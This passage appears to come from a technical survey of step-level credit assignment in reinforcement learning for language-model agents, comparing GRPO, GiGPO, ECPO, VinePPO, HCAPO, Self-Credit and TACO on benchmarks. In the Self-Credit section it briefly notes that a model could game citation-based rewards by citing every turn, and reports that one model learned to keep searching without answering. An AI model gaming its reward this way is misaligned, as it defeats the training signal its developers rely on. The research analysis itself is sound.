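Fu and colleagues came closer to varying only the length of the task for a language model. In each turn of their Multi-Countdown task, the model must combine four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 82 from 20, 32, 59 and 75 by calculating 59 − 20 − 32 + 75. An episode contains n unrelated puzzles, and the outcome reward is 1 only if the model solves them all.

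In Matrix Manipulation, the model gets an instruction each turn, such as to rotate a grid of numbers or remove a column. Each result depends on the one before, so an early mistake carries into all the later results. The model has 512 tokens per turn in both tasks, and the training settings stay the same as n grows.

The two tasks are opposite extremes, one made of completely independent subproblems and the other of a single chain. In both, a longer episode contains more of the same kind of work and is less likely to succeed, so the design measures the combined effect of more actions and rarer success.

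Fu and colleagues report that outcome-only training needed exponentially more episodes to reach a given pass rate as they added subproblems. The advantage of rewarding each turn for its own progress grew with the number of subproblems in both tasks, though more slowly in Matrix Manipulation. This agrees with their signal-to-noise theorem, in which the independent puzzles gain most from separate rewards.

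Training should require most of the extra episodes at the beginning, before the model can reliably solve single puzzles. Under the theorem, going from two subproblems to eight multiplies the noise scale by about 64 when the model solves half of the subproblems, but by less than 4 when it solves 80% of them.

### Rewarding progress towards a reference solution

The puzzles can be checked one by one, but most long tasks have no such checks. Fu and colleagues therefore take one reference solution per task and have a language model break it into reasoning points, such as a lemma or an intermediate value. They split each attempt into segments, and another language model judges how many of the points the attempt has reached by the end of each segment. If φₖ is that count after segment k, the segment's reward is

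rₖ = φₖ − φₖ₋₁

In progressive point matching, an attempt that reaches three points in its first quarter and none in its second gets a reward of 3 and then 0. The method can therefore give different credit to different parts of one attempt. It can also learn from an attempt that fails.

Another rule allows for solutions that take a different route. A point also counts as reached if the attempt has reached every later point that depends on it, and reaching the final answer counts as reaching every point. Without this rule, an attempt that reached nine of ten reference points and then failed could earn more reward than a correct solution that used a different method.

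Fu and colleagues prove that these rewards have the same optimal policies as the outcome reward, provided that some policy always reaches the answer. Without this condition, the progress reward can favour a strategy that never succeeds. Suppose one strategy always reaches six points out of ten but never the answer, while another reaches the answer half the time and otherwise reaches nothing. The progress reward averages 6 for the first and 5 for the second.

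To test the method without natural turns, the team used artificial word problems that take 8, 16 or 24 operations to solve. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400 million tokens for each length, and a Gemini model judged its progress after each quarter of the token limit. The success rates were:

| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
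| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Progress, same credit for the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Progress, separate credit for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Outcome-only training worked well on the short problems but barely worked on the longer ones. Separate credit for each segment did not help at 8 operations but was the best of these rewards at 16 and 24. Under the outcome reward, the two longer versions started from the same success rate and ended close together, so the starting rate may matter more than the length itself. This is a weak test, though, because the model learned so little in either case.

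Besides using a denser reward, progressive point matching adds the outcome reward to every segment and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. At 24 operations, success fell from 19.1% to 6.3% without the added outcome reward and to 7.1% with the division restored. Both results are worse than the 9.1% from outcome-only training, so these details matter as much as rewarding progress.

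Progress rewards helped when the agent almost never succeeded. On 382 hard mathematics problems, outcome-only GRPO could learn from only about 0.2% of attempts, and its success rate remained at 0.4% when the trained model had 16,000 tokens to answer. With progress rewards, it could learn from about 95% of attempts, and the success rate rose to 3.5%. On a more ordinary set of problems, the difference was small. Training with progress rewards scored 45.9% on held-out problems, compared with 44.1% for outcome-only training. On the 2025 AIME, outcome-only training did better, at 56.0% against 53.5%.

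### What small tasks can show about large agents

Small tasks allow measurements that would take far too much compute with a real agent. Estimating nearly exact gradients in the control tasks took about two million episodes for each saved policy. At the rate of GRPO's 512-episode terminal run, that many episodes would take roughly 7,000 GPU-hours, a third of the 21,000 that Wei and colleagues used for all their language-model experiments. Without a nearly exact gradient for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a training run is slow because its updates are noisy or because they are biased.

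Small tasks can also show that a mechanism is enough on its own to slow learning. On the digit task, misplaced credit slows learning even though the agent gets its reward at once and can always find the right answer by chance, so difficulty in exploring can't explain the result.

These numbers don't carry over to language models. The control agents start untrained, with a few thousand parameters in the policy network, and each update is a step of fixed length along the gradient estimate. A language model starts with useful behavior and usually trains with an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update, sometimes on slightly outdated episodes. Under those conditions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients predicts progress less reliably. A batch size of 65,536 for 200 motor commands therefore can't be used to determine the batch size for an agent that takes 200 turns.

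A different limitation of artificial language tasks is their uniformity. Every Countdown puzzle is about equally hard, and the model cannot return to an earlier puzzle. A coding agent can repair earlier mistakes, but it may also misread the bug report on the first turn and fail even if the other 59 turns are competent.

A more direct experiment would train one model on short and long versions of the same agent task, chosen so that the model starts with the same success rate on both. Any difference in learning speed would then come from the extra actions, not from rarer success.

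## Experiments that give credit to single steps

If poor credit assignment slows learning, a method that credits single steps more accurately should learn faster from the same episodes. Most trials of such methods report large gains, but many of the methods also change something else, such as how long the agent works or how often its attempts succeed. The gains are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that poor credit assignment slows learning. Judgements about single steps are also noisier than judgements about whole episodes, because they usually rest on fewer attempts.

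### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

GRPO compares whole attempts at a task. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which also compares single actions that the agent took in the same situation. This works because agents keep returning to the same web page or room. In the paper's household tasks, more than 65% of situations came up more than once within a group of attempts.

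Suppose two attempts at buying a lamp reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In the second, it clicks "next page" and never finds the lamp. GRPO would reward the wrong click as much as the right one.

GiGPO collects the three actions taken on the results page. It multiplies the final reward of each by a discount of 0.95 for every action that still had to follow, and then subtracts the average:

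| Action on the results page | Actions still to follow | Discounted reward | Minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right item | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Wrong item | 3 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page | attempt fails | 0 | −0.60 |

The method adds this step-level advantage to the ordinary GRPO advantage. One version also divides both parts by their standard deviations. If a situation occurs only once, there is nothing to compare, so the action gets only the GRPO advantage.

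The ranking in the table is right, but the wrong click still gets a positive score. It ranks below the right click only because of the discount. Without the discount, both clicks would get +0.33. The discount also rewards finishing quickly, which GRPO's advantage doesn't do. In tasks with a limit on turns, some of GiGPO's gain could therefore come from agents wasting fewer turns.

When situations do recur, the comparison can remove a lot of noise. In the left-right problem, every attempt that starts with a left succeeds, so the comparison gives no credit at the later steps. At the first step, it doubles the push towards left. With large groups and no discount, the noise scale falls from 2 to 0.5, but not to 0, because the GRPO part of the advantage still reinforces the useless turns.

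Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on two sets of tasks that most later work also uses. ALFWorld is a text simulation of a household, where the agent has up to 50 turns to do things like clean an object and put it away. In WebShop, it has 15 turns to find and buy a product that fits a description. They trained Qwen2.5 models with groups of eight attempts and three random seeds. The table shows success rates, taking the better of GiGPO's two versions in each row:

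| Model size | Tasks | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.7% |
| 1.5 billion | WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion | ALFWorld | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| 7 billion | WebShop | 68.7% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

GiGPO needs no extra attempts and no critic, and its calculations add about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. In the comparison, GiGPO and GRPO therefore used nearly the same amount of computation. Removing either the step-level or the episode-level part of the advantage lowered success rates.

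GiGPO depends on recognizing when two situations are the same. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the idea to agents that call software interfaces, matches situations by identical text. Situations with identical text can have different histories. For example, the description of a kitchen may be the same before and after the agent has washed the apple. On a task where the text almost never repeats, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

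### Lucky actions and the price of finer credit

Comparing actions taken in the same situation is unreliable when the agent has tried one of them only once. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation in ALFWorld that came up in eight attempts. The agent took action A in seven of them, and six of those succeeded. It took action B in the remaining attempt, which also succeeded.

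GiGPO subtracts the average success rate, 0.875, from each outcome and divides by the standard deviation, 0.33. Action B gets +0.38, while the seven uses of A average −0.05. Training therefore favours B because of a single success, although an action that works only half the time would have a 50% chance of the same result.

Lopsided comparisons like this become more common as the agent improves, because it settles on one action in most situations and tries the others only occasionally. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the share of repeated situations with lopsided comparisons rose from 9% to 28% during training. They attribute swings in reward late in training to these comparisons.

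The error is noise, not a consistent preference for rare actions. If B had failed, GiGPO would have given it −1.73, so an action that works half the time still loses probability on average. But a rare action may not be sampled often enough for these errors to average out before training changes the policy.

Their remedy, Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO), has two parts. The first is shrinkage, which pulls the average result of each action towards the average for the situation:

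shrunken average = (n × action's average + κ × situation's average) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of times the agent tried the action, and κ is 2 in the experiments. This is like adding two imaginary tries with average results. Action B drops from 1 to 0.92, which cuts its lead over the situation's average to a third of what it was. Action A barely changes, from 0.857 to 0.861.

The second part is a gate that scales down the whole comparison when the choice of action explains little of the variation in results. In the example, the choice explains only 2% of the variation, because most of it is between attempts that all took action A.

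With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ECPO improved on GiGPO's success rate by 5.2 points on ALFWorld (from 87.5% to 92.7%) and 7.3 points on WebShop (from 64.6% to 71.9%). Shrinkage alone reached 89.8% on ALFWorld, and the gate alone reached 89.6%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 on WebShop. On ALFWorld tasks that involve two objects, the smaller model did worse with ECPO (81.7%) than with GiGPO (91.7%).

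The WebShop gain also depends on the version of GiGPO used for comparison. Li, Zhou and colleagues used the version that divides by the standard deviation. The version without that division scored 67.4% in the original tests, which would reduce the gain to 4.5 points.

ECPO probably does not work by holding back lucky actions, because two details of the method cancel that effect in its own example. After shrinking the averages, ECPO divides them by their standard deviation, which has also shrunk, and this raises B's advantage to +1.34. The gate would then reduce the advantage to almost nothing, but the experiments kept the gate at 0.5 or above in every situation that passed a basic check. B therefore ends up with about +0.67, more than the +0.38 it gets from GiGPO.

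The gain more likely comes from ECPO giving every use of an action in a given situation the same averaged score. Under GiGPO, each successful use of A gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65, even though the agent took the same action each time and later events made the difference. ECPO also gives no step-level credit in the first few turns of an episode. The measurements fit this explanation, since ECPO hardly changed the range between the highest and lowest advantages with the groups of eight attempts used for the main results, though it narrowed the range by 20% with groups of four.

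More attempts per group also help. GiGPO's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 71.9% with four attempts to 87.5% with eight and 90.6% with ten. ECPO was still 3.9 points ahead with ten.

The diagnosis behind ECPO therefore holds up better than the explanation of its remedy. Step-level credit carries more information about each action but has fewer samples behind it, so the best estimate is usually a mixture of fine and coarse credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the ideal proportions. If the errors of the two estimates are unrelated, the weight on step-level credit should be

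w = M_E / (M_E + M_S)

where M_E and M_S are the mean squared errors of the episode-level and step-level estimates. If the step-level error is twice the episode-level one, the best weight is one third, and the mixture has a third less error than episode-level credit alone.

In the paper's ALFWorld experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, episode-level credit alone reached a success rate of 85.9%, step-level credit alone reached 84.6%, and an equal mixture reached 93.1%. A mixture that gave more weight to step-level credit where the agent's response was unusually improbable reached 96.9%. Randomly shuffling those weights among the steps of each episode lowered success to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps received them. However, the 96.9% comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, and ALFWorld success rates often differ by several points between runs.

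### Restarting from intermediate points

Another way to get enough samples for each step is to return to a point in the middle of an attempt and finish the task several times from there. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that solve mathematics problems. Restarting is easy for these models because only the text so far has to be restored.

VinePPO samples nine new endings from the start of each reasoning step. If two of the nine endings sampled before a step succeed, and seven of the nine sampled after it do, the step gets an advantage of 7/9 − 2/9, or about 0.56. VinePPO uses the new endings only to estimate the advantage and trains the model on the original answer.

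The estimate is unbiased but noisy. When the true chance of success stays at 50%, a step that changes nothing still gets a random advantage of about 0.24 in either direction, compared with 0.5 when every step is credited from the final result. The noise disappears once the outcome is certain, because all the endings are the same.

These restarts also give the most direct evidence for the diagnosis. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how much each step in a sample of answers changed the chance of success, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all. In one example, only the second step mattered, and after it the model always reached the right result.

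VinePPO and PPO differ only in how they estimate the chance of success, so comparing them isolates the effect of that estimate. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several other methods on two sets of problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Every method trained on 64 attempts per problem, but VinePPO also generated extra endings, so elapsed time is the fairer measure. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds of the time with the larger.

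Increasing the number of new endings per step from one to three and then nine raised accuracy each time and shortened training overall. Only the accuracy of the credit changed, while the problems, rewards and attempts used for training stayed the same, so the comparison can test the diagnosis.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked PPO's critic against 256 new endings from each step. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in results, which is good by the usual measure. But when it had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. A critic can predict results well by recognizing which problems are easy, but that doesn't help it judge the steps within one solution.

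Restarts require much more computation for an agent. Nine new endings from each of 60 turns amount to about 270 full-length attempts for every attempt used in training. For each restart, the system also has to restore the files, web pages and running programs to their state at that turn.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by choosing one restart point in a failed attempt. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model tries to find its first mistake, returns to the point just before it and samples a group of new endings. Training then changes only what comes after the restart. The team also tested restarts from a randomly chosen step for comparison.

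In their theory, the benefit of choosing good restart points depends on p, the share of situations where some action would clearly do better than the current policy. Choosing restart points with a perfect guide to these situations could cut the number of samples required by a factor of 1/p² and multiply the guaranteed improvement per update by 1/p. At p = 0.1, that means 100 times fewer samples and ten times the guaranteed improvement. Both figures compare worst-case guarantees and assume that the other situations offer almost nothing to learn.

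SRPO did better than GRPO and random restarts across ten sets of reasoning problems. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it learned two to three times as fast as either. The model sometimes misjudged where its first mistake was. When the text before the restart contained no error, the new endings corrected the answer nearly twice as often as when it contained one.

Well-placed restarts make successes more frequent as well as showing which steps led to them, and the higher success rate may account for part of this gain. On the no-mistakes task with p = 0.9 and 20 steps, an attempt succeeds 12% of the time. If the agent restarts just before a mistake at step 11, the first ten steps are already right, and it succeeds 35% of the time. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success then rises from 65% to 97%.

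### Judging actions once the outcome is known

A finished episode already contains information about its own steps, so it's possible to assign credit without sampling new endings. Earlier work in reinforcement learning developed several ways to use this information. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) trains a network to predict the final score from the sequence of situations and actions, then moves the reward to the steps where the prediction changed.

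Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues also proposed in 2019, compares two probabilities. One is π(a), the probability that the policy gave to an action at the time. The other is h(a), the probability that the agent took this action, given how the episode ended. By Bayes' rule,

chance of success after a = chance of success before a × h(a) / π(a)

In the left-right problem, the policy goes left at the first step half the time, so π is 0.5. Every successful episode starts with a left, so h is 1. The ratio h/π is therefore 2, which matches the effect of going left: it raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1. At the second step, successful episodes contain as many rights as lefts, so the ratio is 1 and the action gets no credit. Hindsight thus recovers the true advantages when the probabilities are exact.

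The method can give useless actions too much credit when the final situation preserves a trace of everything the agent did. If the agent still has a useless spoon at the end, it must have picked the spoon up, so that action looks essential. COCOA, by Meulemans and colleagues (2023), avoids this by estimating how much an action contributed to the reward itself, or to the features that predict it, rather than to one exact final situation.

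*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Older versions had to train a separate network to estimate h. The paper's method, HCAPO, instead puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and calculates the probability the model then gives each action it took. Actions with a high ratio get extra credit on top of the GRPO advantage. In successful episodes, HCAPO removes any negative hindsight credit, so useless actions still keep their full GRPO credit.

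HCAPO, however, divides h by its average over all the actions in the episode instead of by π, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose knowing the outcome raises the probability of a decisive action from 0.3 to 0.6, while a routine action has a probability of 0.99 either way. The true ratios, h/π, are 2 and 1. If these are the only two actions in the episode, the average of h is 0.795 and HCAPO's ratios are 0.75 and 1.25, so the routine action gets more credit.

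Even so, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, success rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, about the same as GiGPO's results. An optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring turns raised ALFWorld to 96.9%. That step makes credit coarser, so the extra 5.5 points fit the trade-off between detail and noise better than the view that finer credit always helps.

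### Dividing the episode at milestones

Some tasks have natural stages. To put a clean apple in the fridge, an agent has to find the apple, wash it and then store it. GRPO would penalize all three stages even if only the last one failed.

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (ICML 2026) introduces BEACON, which divides each episode into segments at milestones. It rewards progress within each segment and calculates one advantage for the segment and another for the whole episode. A failure in the last segment then has less effect on the credit for the first.

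On the longer ALFWorld tasks, BEACON succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. The share of attempts that provided a useful learning signal rose from 23.7% to 82.0%. This increase suggests that much of the gain comes from rewarding partial progress in failed attempts, as other partial-progress rewards do, and not only from dividing credit better within successful ones.

GRPO also scored 53.5% on two-object tasks in Feng and colleagues' tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the two figures may be the same measurement. GiGPO, another step-level method, reached 91.7% on those tasks when Li, Zhou and colleagues ran it. BEACON's lead over other step-level methods could therefore be far smaller than its lead over GRPO.

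### Letting the model name its decisive turns

Research tasks on the web rarely have milestones that a program can check. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) have the model identify the turns that mattered. When its history grows too long, the model writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. The summary replaces the history, and the training algorithm uses the citations to decide which turns get extra credit.

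A model could exploit this by citing every turn, so the method checks the citations against other attempts at the same question. It treats two searches as the same action if they return largely the same documents. The rules are:

- A cited turn in a successful attempt normally gets a larger advantage.
- If at least two successes and no failures cite it, the advantage grows further.
- If a failed attempt also cites it, the extra credit disappears.
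- If at least two failures and no successes cite it, the penalty in those failed attempts can grow.

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent searches a fixed collection of documents to answer difficult questions. They also tested the agents without some parts of the method. One of the rivals, SUPO, writes summaries but gives every turn the same credit:

| Training method | Accuracy, 8 billion | Accuracy, 32 billion |
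|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| GiGPO | 26.1% | 38.2% |
| SUPO | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% |
| Self-Credit without the check against other attempts | 28.9% | 41.0% |
| Self-Credit with randomly chosen turns | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Self-Credit applied to all turns | 27.7% | 42.2% |

SUPO is the fairest comparison because it separates the effect of the credit from the benefit of summarizing. Self-Credit scored 8.5 points higher than SUPO with the smaller model and 10.1 points higher with the larger. With the smaller model, Self-Credit used 38 turns per question and SUPO used 13, so Self-Credit may have done better simply by searching for longer. With the larger model, both methods used about 40 turns, so that result is stronger evidence for the credit itself.

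The smaller model did worse than SUPO when it relied on its own judgement without the check against other attempts. Removing only the larger penalty for repeated failures reduced accuracy even more, to 26.5% and 34.9%, and the smaller model learned to keep searching without committing to an answer.

The test set had only 83 questions, so one question is worth 1.2 points. Each main result averages three runs, but all three use the same questions, so averaging doesn't remove the noise from the choice of questions.

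### How much of the gain comes from better credit

Another team also found that GiGPO outperforms GRPO on ALFWorld. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports new runs of both methods with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which GRPO reached 75.8% and GiGPO 85.5%. The team was promoting a third method, which reached 90.1%, so it had no reason to favor GiGPO.

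But changes in the training setup can matter as much as the method. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GRPO scored 72.8% on ALFWorld. The later experiments on mixing fine and coarse credit trained the same model with episode-level credit alone, which is essentially GRPO, and reached 85.9%. They ran 300 updates instead of 150 and reported the best checkpoint's score. The 13-point difference is almost as large as GiGPO's original gain over GRPO.

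GiGPO's results have improved in the same way. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares actions by both the current situation and what led up to it, and it reports separate results for an old and a new version of the shared training software. With the new software and a longer history in the prompt, GiGPO reached 93.3% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, up from 86.7% in the original tests. This 6.6-point gain is larger than ECPO's gain over GiGPO.

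Many papers copy the scores of earlier methods instead of running those methods again. The GRPO scores that Tan and colleagues compare with HCAPO's are identical to those in the GiGPO paper. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reruns one earlier method and takes the scores of the others from these two papers. If the new method runs on newer software or trains for longer than the earlier ones did, the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from how it assigns credit to steps.

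GiGPO performed much worse outside the tasks it was developed on. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, it beat GRPO with the 32-billion-parameter model but did slightly worse than GRPO with the 8-billion one. On GAIA, a test of web research, a small Gemma model scored 23.4% before training, 34.3% after training with GRPO and 13.3% after training with GiGPO.

The agents' behaviour on BrowseComp-Plus offers a possible explanation. The smaller GiGPO agent used 6.7 turns per question, against 10.8 for GRPO, and never opened a document that contained the answer. A discount that rewards finishing quickly would encourage short searches, though a failure to match equivalent situations could also have hurt the agent. A shorter episode usually means less wandering in a household simulation, but in research it can mean that the agent gave up before finding the evidence.

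The experiments also cover a narrow range of tasks and models. ALFWorld tasks last at most 50 turns and WebShop tasks at most 15. Situations recur often in both, and success rates on ALFWorld are now close to 100%. Most of the models have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A coding agent that takes hundreds of actions in a repository it has never seen would rarely reach exactly the same situation twice, and restarting it many times would take a lot of compute.

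Almost all the results come from teams testing their own methods, and the methods don't always use comparable amounts of compute. GiGPO needs almost no more compute than GRPO. HCAPO scores each action a second time with the outcome in the prompt, and some Self-Credit agents take several times as many turns as the agents they are compared with.

The most convincing experiments change only how credit is assigned. VinePPO replaces only PPO's estimates of the chance of success, and it outperforms PPO by more when each estimate uses more sampled completions. In another experiment, shuffling the weights that balance fine and coarse credit lowered performance on ALFWorld by more than eight points, although each episode kept the same set of weights. Together, these results are good evidence that misplaced credit slows learning on mathematics problems and short household tasks. The size of the effect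 is still unknown for agents that take hundreds of actions.

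## Actions rewarded by luck: the mechanism and the evidence

Useless actions in successful episodes receive spurious credit, which averages out over many independent episodes. The effect can last if an early update changes which actions the policy samples next, as experiments on very small problems clearly show. The evidence from language models is less direct. Useless or garbled text does appear in rewarded answers, and the developers of one large coding model report that it can become more common late in training, but these studies don't link a model's habit to particular lucky episodes.

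### What one lucky success reinforces

Suppose a GRPO group of 16 attempts to fix a bug contains one success. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the success gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. Every action in the successful attempt gets +3.87, whether it fixed the bug, had no effect or nearly caused the attempt to fail.

How much an action gains overall also depends on the failures. Suppose all 16 attempts face the same choice between A and B, and the successful one took A. The pushes on the log-odds of A then add up to

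0.26 × (number of failed attempts that took B)

because each failure that also took A cancels 0.26 of the 3.87. A routine action that nearly every attempt contains gains almost nothing. An unusual action that only the success contains gains the full 3.87. A lone success therefore favours its own oddest actions, such as a strange word or an unneeded command.

If the odd action is useless, its average push is still zero. It is 15 times as likely to turn up in a failure, where it loses 0.26, as in the success, where it gains 3.87. But these small losses and rare large gains take a long time to balance. An action that appears once in 1,000 attempts will be in the lone success only about once in 1,000 groups. (The limit on how far one update may move a probability softens the effect.)

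Luck also matters when successes are common. In the coin-flip task with 200 choices, a batch of 16 episodes pushes the decisive choice by a total of 4 and a typical irrelevant one by about 1. But about 15 of the 199 irrelevant choices (about 7.7%) are pushed by at least 2 in one direction or the other by chance, which is at least half as much as the decisive choice.

More episodes soon separate the decisive choice from the other 199. After four batches, its total is 16, and the chance that any of the others has reached 8 is below 2%. The real effect grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the accidental ones grow only with its square root.

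### Why an early push can last

This calculation assumes that the policy hardly changes from one batch to the next. In real training, each update changes the policy that produces the next batch, so chance results early on can affect the data in later batches.

Suppose one way of fixing bugs passes on 60% of attempts and another passes on 50%, and the agent uses each in 8 of 16 attempts. About 25% of the time, the worse method gets more passes. If the update then makes the better method less common, the agent tries it less often in the next batch. The average update still favours the better method, but once the agent uses that method only 5% of the time, the average update is about a fifth as large as it was at 50%. If the two methods are equally good, the average update favours neither, and an early lead can persist.

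Step-level comparisons are open to the same accident when an action's only try succeeds, as in the example behind ECPO.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this feedback between sampling and updating through controlled experiments in *Beyond variance reduction*. They call an update committal if it makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it just took, whether good or bad. In their simplest test, an agent repeatedly chose between one option worth 1 and another worth 0. They set the baseline to −1, so even the worthless option exceeded it and became more likely each time the agent chose it. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the share of runs that settled on the worthless option rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased.

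The agent used the natural policy gradient, which in this problem divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. This method can push probabilities towards 0 or 1 very quickly. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient eventually finds the better option here, but in their experiments with a negative baseline, it could also stay stuck for a long time.

A pass-or-fail reward avoids this trap with any baseline between 0 and 1. Choosing the worthless option then makes the agent less likely to choose it again, and the agent learns the right one. The agent can still fall into the trap when an inferior option also earns some reward.

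Chung and colleagues trained an agent to choose among three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, with a starting policy that chose them about 0.6%, 12% and 88% of the time. While the average reward is low, the 0.7 option counts as better than expected, so the agent can settle on it before trying the best option enough. This happened in some of the 15 runs with the baseline that minimizes gradient noise. Every run reached the best option when that baseline was raised by 0.5, but when it was lowered by 0.5, the runs settled quickly, some on a worse option. The raised and lowered baselines produce exactly the same amount of noise, so noise can't explain why their results differed.

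The pattern also appeared on a longer task. The agent started in one of four connected rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the two neighbouring rooms and a goal worth 1 in the farthest. Lower baselines made entropy fall faster and left more agents stuck on poor policies. With the lowest baseline, the agent ended up unable to reach any goal within the time limit. The researchers calculated the exact value of every action in this experiment, so even with perfect credit assignment, an agent can lock into a poor policy if it stops trying the alternatives.

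### How quickly is too quickly?

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, worked out when an update commits to an action too fast. If the agent happens to draw the same action at every update, and the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks like 1/t^κ after t updates, then κ is the method's committal rate for that action. A method can be certain of finding the best action only if κ is at most 1 for every inferior action.

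The limit of 1 comes from multiplying the chances of drawing the same action each time. If the probability of trying something else at update t is 1/t², starting from the second update, the agent has a 50% chance of never trying anything else. If that probability is 1/t, the agent is certain to try something else eventually.

In the setting Mei and colleagues study, where all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, the ordinary policy gradient has a committal rate of 1. The natural policy gradient has an infinite rate and can settle permanently on any action, however bad. They prove that there is a trade-off between speed and safety. If a method commits to some inferior action at the same rate as to the best one, it can't both be guaranteed to find the best action and settle on an action faster than 1/t.

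They use this result to explain why the same algorithm can succeed with one random seed and fail with another, since PPO and related methods derive from the natural policy gradient. Running several seeds and keeping the best one helps. If 22% of runs fail, as at Chung and colleagues' largest step size, the chance that three independent runs all fail is only about 1%.

A good baseline also makes lock-in less likely. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the natural policy gradient can reliably reach the best policy if the baseline is the policy's current expected reward, and attributes this to less aggressive updates. GRPO's group average estimates the same quantity, so GRPO should be less prone to lock-in than the worst cases above. But that proof, like those of Mei and colleagues, assumes that each action always gets the same reward. On a long task, the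 same action can lead to a pass in one attempt and a failure in the next.

Another remedy is to keep sampling every option and correct the updates for the change in how often each one is sampled. Chung and colleagues prove that this works for any bounded baseline, as long as each option's probability of being sampled at step t falls more slowly than 1/√t. The remedy suits a problem with three options better than a language model, because a model that chose even 1% of its tokens at random from the whole vocabulary would put about 100 random tokens in a 10,000-token answer.

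These experiments show that early lock-in occurs for choices that affect the reward. They don't test irrelevant choices, because the small problems contain none. An irrelevant choice fixed by luck doesn't lower the reward during training, but it can do harm later if the action wastes time or money, makes the agent's reasoning harder to read, or spreads through the shared network to situations where it matters.

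### Flawed tokens in successful answers

In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for undeserved credit, which they call positive-credit contamination, in language models. They took answers with a positive advantage from the first 50 GRPO updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in them. The marked passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens, depending on the checkpoint.

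One successful answer to a geometry problem begins with a pointless table, broken formulas and fragments of unrelated text in two languages. The model then restates the problem and solves it. The answer's advantage was 2.65, which means it was the only success in its group of eight, and GRPO gave the fragments the same credit as the solution.

This evidence is observational. It shows that GRPO rewards flawed tokens, but not that it makes them more common. The same tokens also lose credit when they appear in failed attempts, so the gains and losses could cancel and leave the number of flawed tokens unchanged.

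A controlled experiment in the same paper shows that misplaced credit can slow learning. At each step of an artificial task, the agent chooses among 100,000 actions, a few of which earn a point. One version of training credits each action only with the point it earns, if any, and the other credits every action with the episode's total. After 8,000 updates, the first version scored higher in every setting. Its lead was larger when episodes were longer, fewer actions earned points and groups were smaller. This result agrees with the digit task and the Countdown experiments, but the reward here is a sum of points rather than a single pass or fail. The scores after 8,000 updates also don't show whether the second version was stuck or just slow.

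Lou and colleagues then tried to remove the undeserved credit with a method called TACO. It reduces the positive credit of a token if its probability p is below

0.01 × e^(−H)

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. When the model is almost certain what comes next, the threshold is close to 1%. When it is undecided between two equally likely tokens, the threshold is 0.5%. This leaves more room for rare tokens where the model is exploring. A token at a tenth of the threshold keeps 19% of its credit, and no token keeps less than 10%. Penalties in failed answers stay the same.

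TACO raised the average score on eight sets of mathematics and science questions by between 2.2 and 3.2 points over GRPO in four models. On average, it reduced the credit of only about 1.9% of the tokens in successful answers. Lou and colleagues also changed how the method selects and treats tokens, using the smallest model, for which GRPO averaged 28.6%:

| Tokens that lose credit | Average score |
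|---|---|
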